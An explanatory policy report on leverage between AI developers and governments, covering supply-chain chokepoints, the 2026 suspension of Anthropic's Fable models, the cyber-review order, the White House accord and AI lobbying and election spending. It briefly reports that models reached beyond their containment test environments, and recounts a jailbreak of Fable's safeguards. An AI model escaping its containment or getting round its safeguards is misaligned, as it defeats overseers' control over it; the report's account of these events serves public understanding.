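# How AI companies and states gain power over each other, and how to compare the channels

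## What gives a government or an AI company power over the other?

Governments and the companies that build advanced AI depend on each other. The companies need legal permission to operate, chips, electricity, investors and paying customers, all of which governments control or influence to some degree. Governments want what the companies make for their armies, offices and economies. Each side can gain influence by supplying or withholding what the other wants. The most important companies are the frontier AI developers, which build models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

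The leading AI companies are now very large. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it and some of its existing shareholders were selling the public 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, serves around one billion people (Epoch AI, 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. Segal also argues that states cannot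 do without the leading developers, because those companies hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of the models' strengths and weaknesses.

However, comparing a company's valuation with a national budget is a poor way to predict which would give way in a dispute. A company worth $1.5 trillion cannot arrest anyone, pass a statute or close a border. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes states and AI companies as holding different kinds of power. States have authority over markets, strategic supplies and the firms themselves. The firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

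### Power, dependence and leverage

Power means the ability of a state or company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, which is broad enough to include a subsidy, because a subsidy enables. *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), defines A's power over B more narrowly, as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A company that is glad to take a subsidy doesn't resist, so under Emerson's definition the subsidy is not yet an exercise of power. It may become one when the government asks for something in return.

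Emerson's main complaint was about people who treat power as a possession. "X is powerful" means very little until somebody adds over whom. Emerson started instead from dependence, which is how much one side needs what the other controls, given how hard it is to replace. A's dependence on B goes up with how much A wants the thing. It goes down as the thing becomes easier to get elsewhere, once A has counted the cost of going elsewhere. Power is the same quantity seen from the other end:

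$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$ and $P_{BA} = D_{AB}$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and vice versa. If one side is less dependent than the other, it has an advantage equal to the difference. If both are heavily and equally dependent, neither dominates, but each can still influence the other a great deal.

*Interdependence*, an explainer from the University of Connecticut, gives an everyday example. Abe and Mary both like company and bowling. Mary is new in town and knows few people, while Abe has plenty of friends. Each gets something from the other, but if they fall out, Abe can call another friend while Mary stays at home. A party's outside option is what it can still get if the relationship breaks down, and Abe's is better. So Mary may go out with Abe to meet his friends even if she doesn't much like him, or pay for his game when he says he doesn't feel like going. If she then joins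 a bowling league, Abe loses most of his advantage even though nothing about him has changed.

Leverage is power that comes from being able to give or withhold something the other side values. Emerson's equations imply four ways for the weaker side to improve its position. It can want the thing less, find another source, make the stronger side want more from it, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives. Companies and states use versions of these. Google designs its own AI chips, which reduces its need for other companies' chips. A government can hire its own AI developers to rely less on the big firms. Companies sometimes fend off regulation by threatening to relocate, so governments that agree on common rules leave them fewer places to go.

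### Having something the other side wants

A resource gives its holder leverage only if the other side needs it, lacks a good substitute, and believes the holder might withhold it. Many impressive resources don't meet all three conditions.

A government can put pressure on an AI company by refusing to buy from it. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, a term broad enough to include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 rose 1,300%, to $16.28 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so it did not need federal sales to grow. The government had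 a second means of pressure, a supply-chain risk designation, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security and which restricts its use in government work. The designation may have a wider effect because it can also frighten private customers, as Anthropic warned its investors.

Some suppliers are much harder to replace than others. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, so a chipmaker that lost access to them could not buy them elsewhere. A developer that loses one cloud provider can usually rent from another, though switching takes time and money.

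It is harder to judge from outside whether the target believes a threat. Singh and Reuel suggest that a state could cut AI firms off from a state-backed electricity grid, or merely threaten to. But Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) calculated in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that the 20 largest listed AI firms made up 30–40% of stock market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands at the end of 2025. That group includes chipmakers and firms like Apple, so it is much broader than the frontier developers. A government that cut off power to its AI industry would also hurt a good part of its citizens' savings, and a company that knows this may decide the threat is a bluff and defy it. The company would be unwise to count on that, because governments do sometimes carry out threats that hurt themselves. The Pentagon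 declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk at a time when, as Segal points out, Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

Power is also hard to judge when the two sides are not in conflict. In Emerson's account, power is a potential that becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather not do. A government and a company that never quarrel may have no power over each other, or so much that neither wants to test it.

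### Five channels, in both directions

Leverage between states and AI companies runs through five main channels, meaning routes by which one side applies it to the other:

- Law: a government can permit, delay, forbid or punish what a company does, and the company can try to shape the rules.
- Purchasing: a government can attach conditions to what it buys, and a seller can refuse the conditions or the sale.
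- Ownership: people and states that put money into a company may get votes, board seats or vetoes for it, or they may get only a share of the profits.
- Computing power, or compute: whoever controls the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on can decide who gets them.
- Technical reliance: once a government has built its work around a model that it does not control, the company that does control the model can change it, restrict it or take it away.

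Other groupings are possible, such as Singh and Reuel's division into political, economic and technical means. The channels also overlap. For example, a licence to export chips belongs under both law and compute.

A government and an AI company can both become stronger by working together. Governments pay for AI research, subsidise domestic firms and sometimes give them priority access to chips, and the firms' products can make public services and armies work better. Singh and Reuel wrote partly to argue against the zero-sum view that whatever a company gains, a state must lose.

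If a government subsidises a developer and then runs its offices on that developer's models, both are better off, but both also have more to lose from a split. In Emerson's terms, each now depends more on the other, so each has more power over the other. Whether two parties gain from a relationship tells you little about which of them has more power in it, and vice versa.

### From chips to users

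How much power a government or AI company has over the other depends largely on its place in the AI supply chain. Frost and colleagues divide this chain into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications.

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The latest generations of chips require its extreme ultraviolet machines, and the two other big lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have not produced a working equivalent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make chips that other companies have designed. It has about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced chips, according to figures the OECD collected. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, used its technology. The American company Nvidia designs most of these accelerators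 but manufactures none. Estimates give it over 80% of the market for graphics processors used in AI. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply most of the memory chips.

The chips then go into data centres, where a few American firms own most of the computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every chip. Data centres also need a lot of electricity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long contracts with them, and the industry is also investing in restarting nuclear plants.

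Among the companies that build models, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories can use the huge numbers of chips their parent companies own, but have to share them with the parents' other businesses. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, rents part of its computing capacity to two of its competitors, Anthropic and Google.

The users at the far end include people with a chatbot on their phones, governments, and businesses that build a model into their own work and pay by usage. Those businesses brought in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

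China has a partly separate chain. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each work across most of the five layers. In 2025, the Chinese firm Huawei had an estimated 28% of China's AI accelerator market, against Nvidia's 54%.

A chokepoint is a point in the supply chain that others must pass through and that one party can close. ASML's machines are the clearest example, followed by TSMC's factories. Private companies own these chokepoints, but the government of a country where a company has its home or its factories can order it to cut off access. The United States has done this with export controls on advanced chips, which require a government licence before the chips go to foreign buyers. Chesterman emphasises how few firms and jurisdictions are involved. Most governments have no chokepoint on their territory and take part in the supply chain only as customers.

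### Neither side is a single actor

Neither a government nor a company is a single decision-maker, though the discussion so far has treated each as one. In the dispute over Anthropic, for example, different parts of the US government took conflicting positions within eight months. The president gave an order in February, and the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued the designation. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

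Congress also has its own aims. It writes the statutes that agencies rely on and approves government spending, and it subsidised the chip industry through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Policy can also change after an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. Because of these divisions, a company can appeal from one part of the state to another or wait for the next president, but it cannot rely on any one official's promise.

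Companies divide along different lines. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes at least five groups with different rights. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters through a single share. Employees vote on a few questions, ordinary shareholders have one vote per share, and the shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry almost no votes.

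That last group has more power in practice than on paper, because a partner may also be a supplier. Cloud companies commonly invest billions in a developer that agrees to use their data centres in return. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in 2024 on roughly those terms. Anthropic has since promised at least $389.9 billion in future cloud spending to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and it owes much of this regardless of how many customers it has. Kahn points out that many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. A government could try to put pressure on Anthropic through its suppliers.

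An AI developer's suppliers may not share its interests. Export controls on chips cost Nvidia sales abroad, but they may help an American developer by keeping those chips from its foreign rivals.

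## How do governments use legal authority over AI models?

A government can pass rules in advance that apply to every developer, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Officials can also apply existing powers, often written for something else, to one company at a time. The Trump administration mostly took this second approach in 2026. Congress had passed no law on releasing frontier models, yet between 12 June and 8 July the administration forced one company's newest models off the market and held back another company's launch.

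### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Defenders can use such a model to fix the flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, which instructs federal agencies but does not by itself bind private companies. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lays out a process with four steps:

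1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA build a classified benchmark to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
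4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary for developers. One clause rules out reading the order as authority for a compulsory licence. Another clause, which turned out to matter more, leaves every agency's existing powers intact. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

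The order has no step for releasing the model to the public. Its 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, although some news reports described it as a review before public release. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay in Just Security, points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the early-access period lasts. In theory, a model could stay restricted to those partners indefinitely. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the opposite case, in which the 30 days run out while the government and the developer still disagree about whether the model is safe. The order's text would then let the developer go ahead.

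The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Agencies had 60 days to work out the details and reportedly finished in early August, but the administration kept the result secret. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it. There is also some doubt about who does the judging, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a nominally independent body, to report to it informally.

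### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after signing the order, the administration bypassed it. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

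On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

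The letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Americans could in principle have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

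Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. This is plausible because they had spent the morning asking Anthropic to pull the model altogether. If the article is right, the government deliberately used a law about foreigners to make the model unavailable to Americans.

The two sides gave different accounts of why this happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help someone produce a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

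Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. After more careful testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

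In both versions, Amazon found a way past the safeguards and Anthropic kept Fable running when officials objected. They differ on how dangerous the finding was. The public technical evidence supports Anthropic's version, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her, and told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it. The government has not published its own technical case, so the two cannot be properly compared.

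The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small set of approved American organisations on 26 June (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and significant computing power for government research. Some of this continued older cooperation, but the administration still gained a lot in 18 days.

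### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers goods that cross a border and also "technology", which roughly means information that someone needs to make or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department can require a particular company to get a licence, effective immediately, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that in June the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model for the first time.

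The main legal theory relies on deemed exports. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a Russian colleague on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to Russia, even though the blueprints never leave Ohio. On this theory, letting a foreigner use Fable is like showing that person the blueprints.

Using Fable is arguably not a deemed export, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Users see neither; they get answers to their questions while the model's weights stay on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this is a release. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as one, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls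 to remote access, which suggests that existing controls don't cover it.

The government could reply that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. A skilled person can slowly do this from the version a computer runs, yet sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is good but not decisive, because a court might treat distillation differently if it is cheaper and more common than reconstructing source code.

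Another version of the theory treats the model's output, rather than the model, as the controlled technology. Instructions for breaking into a power station might qualify, and a user who reads them has clearly received them. However, the letter named the models, not any category of output. To justify banning all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

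The letter had other problems. It cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but cut off access for every foreign national, including Canadians. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but Anthropic could have pointed to an exemption for software that is already widely distributed.

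Putting the models on the government's official list of controlled items would have been more orderly, but the list had no suitable category. The Trump administration had dropped the Biden-era rule on model weights, which would have created one. A new category would not have solved the problem of access either, because a control on weights would mainly affect people who handle the weights. Rozenshtein notes that such a control would have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak.

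The third possibility is sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block a wide range of dealings with foreigners. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the law, and a model's answers arguably fall under that exclusion. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. An existing emergency order on communications technology doesn't fit well because it targets imports from foreign adversaries.

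Constitutional questions apply to all three routes. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. They are also harder to shut down in practice. The directive worked because Fable ran on servers where Anthropic could turn it off, and nobody can do that for a model that is already on thousands of other people's computers.

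Rozenshtein called the legal basis for the directive plausible, while the Harvard essay found it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubt mattered less because the Commerce Department had to rely on its theory for only 18 days, and a developer whose best product is offline has strong reasons to settle before a judge can rule.

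### Why companies follow voluntary rules

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had requested the restriction and called it bad news. According to the risk consultancy RANE, OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

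The framework in the June order did not yet exist when officials asked OpenAI to delay its release, so the request was not part of it. OpenAI agreed, and officials later told it that they had no objection. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official nonetheless told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That may be true in a narrow sense, since OpenAI would not obviously have broken any law by refusing.

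It had, however, just seen what happened to Anthropic. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that, because of the directive, companies "will not screw with the White House". Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Officials do not need to make an explicit threat, because the June order does not change agencies' existing powers, and a developer that ignores a voluntary request does not know which of those powers officials might use next.

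The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. Without a published standard, a company has to ask the government instead of testing its own model and going ahead if it passes. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to be expected to follow the voluntary arrangements. Once lawyers give every client advice like Skadden's, they have largely created that expectation.

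Fear explains only part of this cooperation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported that Google and Microsoft had agreed in May, before the order, to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Official testers have security expertise and access to classified information about threats, and a developer would probably rather learn of a dangerous flaw from them than from an attack. Some cooperation would therefore continue even if no one felt threatened.

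### Licensing without a licence

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licensing system, in which the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. The Center is a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which published the complaint about unknown requirements, is on the right.

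A real licensing statute would normally give companies criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, which they now lack and which would limit officials as well as applicants. Under the present arrangement, the government could secretly approve one company's model and stall a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. The Center raises these as hypothetical cases, and there is no evidence that either has happened, though outsiders would find it hard to tell while the framework stays secret.

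The opposing argument, for acting fast, is that a dangerous capability is hard to take back once it spreads, whereas a model switched off by mistake can be switched on again. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes the directive on this view as the conservative choice, which stops the possible export first and leaves the technical details to be argued afterwards. Licensing laws take years to write, so a new one could not have been ready in time to respond to the Amazon report, which arrived on a Thursday night. Officials also said they needed time to strengthen the government's own defences against a model this strong.

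This is a good argument for being able to suspend a model over a weekend, but a weaker defence of what followed. Anthropic could have answered specific technical claims within days, but it said the letter gave no details of the security concern. And if the danger was that attackers could misuse Fable, nationality was an odd basis for restricting access, since Americans also commit cybercrimes. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the shutdown also weakened security by hurting defenders who had been using the models to find and repair flaws.

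Several critics of the directive wanted the government to keep the power to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism. Another writer in Just Security thought that the June order could be the basis of a good review system and that its main fault was not being binding. A statute could allow an emergency suspension that expires after a fixed period unless officials show a judge their evidence. The government could then still act quickly, and its decisions would be much less arbitrary, but Congress would have to pass the statute.

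### Do the rules strengthen the leading firms?

The Just Security essay on the chokepoint state suggests that the biggest companies may welcome the rules the government imposes on them. It builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states exploit chokepoints in economic and information networks. In a "chokepoint state", officials organise government around controlling such points to reward allies and punish enemies, and companies with good access to the president share in the benefits.

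Applied to AI, the argument is that leading developers help write the framework, help choose the trusted partners and gain official approval. Smaller rivals have to seek entry to a system with no published entry criteria. OpenAI's policy proposals, released on the day of the order, also implied a network of government-approved partners. A well-connected company may benefit more from a flexible system run through personal contact than from a statute that treats all companies alike.

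The events of June don't fit this well, because they hurt two of the country's strongest developers. Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days, and OpenAI had to postpone a launch. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation. The burden is also likely to fall on the leaders because only the most capable models cross the threshold. A small developer can release a weaker model without involving the NSA.

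Amazon's role supports a narrower version of the argument. Whatever its motives, Amazon was able to reach senior officials at night and have a model withdrawn within about a day, which few small companies could do. Access to officials is therefore valuable, but it doesn't protect leading firms as a group, and one of them can use it against another. It is still unknown whether the system will also keep out new competitors, because the events of June put pressure on companies that were already leading.

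### The accord and the Federal Trade Commission

By September the administration had shifted its focus from individual models to the companies' internal controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond the test environments meant to contain them. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

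The accord set no dates, so the companies and the White House agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one by 31 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still meet the agreed dates.

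The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as an agreement that the companies will police themselves. According to its text, laws or regulations may follow one day. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". As with GPT-5.6, the pressure to comply comes from the risk of annoying officials who have other powers.

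The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand internal documents and testimony from executives when it investigates a company. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, usually after the fact, and cannot require a developer to get its permission before releasing a model. If a company fights a case, the FTC has to prove it. If the FTC wins or the company settles, the resulting order can impose duties for years, with fines for breaking them. The FTC's authority over deceptive practices may eventually give the accord some legal force, because a company that falsely tells the public that an outside auditor checks its models could face a claim of deception.

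## How do AI companies influence the rules they live under?

AI companies try to shape the rules mainly by lobbying officials, spending money on elections, giving lawmakers expertise and draft laws, and warning that they could move or invest elsewhere. American disclosure laws make much of the money easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether the money changed a rule, because nobody can observe what officials would have done without it.

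### What lobbying buys

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Big, established technology companies still spend the most. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in federal lobbying by 11 companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Between April and June, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Those six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, or about three for every five members of Congress.

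Four years ago Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. In the third quarter of 2026 the three spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO and Issue One, both watchdog groups, seem to count differently, so it would be a mistake to combine their figures into one trend. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million.

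These sums are tiny compared with what companies could gain or lose from the rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia's lobbying budget rose to $4.9 million, while restrictions on selling its best chips to China have cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. At that price, lobbying is worth trying even if its chance of success is small, so a company's decision to spend the money is weak evidence that lobbying works.

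The same article finds that recent national policy has matched what the biggest spenders wanted. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at limiting them. The companies may have persuaded him, but he may also have held that view already, and it is easier to lobby for something a president already favours.

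Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can spend heavily on lobbying and still have very little influence. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company's lobbyists worked on export controls, among other issues, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department between April and June. That quarter, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Some of the company's record spending may have been a response to that setback.

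The evidence that companies get access to officials is clearer. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has a seat on the White House's AI advisory council, and Issue One lists the heads of Nvidia and Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen among other industry figures involved in the administration's policymaking. It also reports that the White House stepped in to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July. That is a real favour, but it doesn't show that the companies shaped any rule.

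### The 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna Brockman. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which favours stricter safety rules.

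AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The count dates from two days after the vote, so late filings could change it.

The industry gave far more than that. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. Part of the gap is unspent money, since Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The group had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

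Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Earle calls the recipient a super PAC, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says Anthropic's gifts went to a nonprofit on condition that it not spend them on elections. This condition is weaker than it looks, because money given for policy work frees other money for campaigning. Public First Action passed $3 million to a committee supporting the candidate Alex Bores, though that money may have come from other donors.

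Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost even though the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much, so money clearly didn't decide the race on its own. Leading the Future had stopped an opponent but gained little for its preferred rules, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

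Both networks then became much more cautious. Five days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in it. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

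Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Democrats took control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits part of their success to anger over data centres. The effect of that anger is hard to separate from that of an ordinary bad year for the president's party. Pro-AI groups were exposed to both because they had spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million) by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

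White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* how a super PAC can claim an impressive record even after a bad election night. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors have copied, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. AI super PACs did much the same, winning races where victory was never in doubt. Most of the money that the two industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

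Donors who spend money on a safe seat may still benefit, because the member may remember who helped. Election spending can also work as a threat, because a legislator who has seen $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write a similar bill. Election results would not show that decision. White argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage comes from this fear and that the November losses have weakened it. The same probably applies to AI money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

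### Expertise and draft laws

Lawmakers have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to a count that POGO cites. To write good bills, they need to understand models that the developers know better than anyone else. That knowledge gives companies some leverage, but lawmakers can also turn to academics, official testers and rival companies. In June, officials used a finding from Amazon's researchers against Anthropic.

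A company that supplies the text of a law can influence details that most legislators would never think about. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to know what the company's proposals would look like as legislation. His statement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

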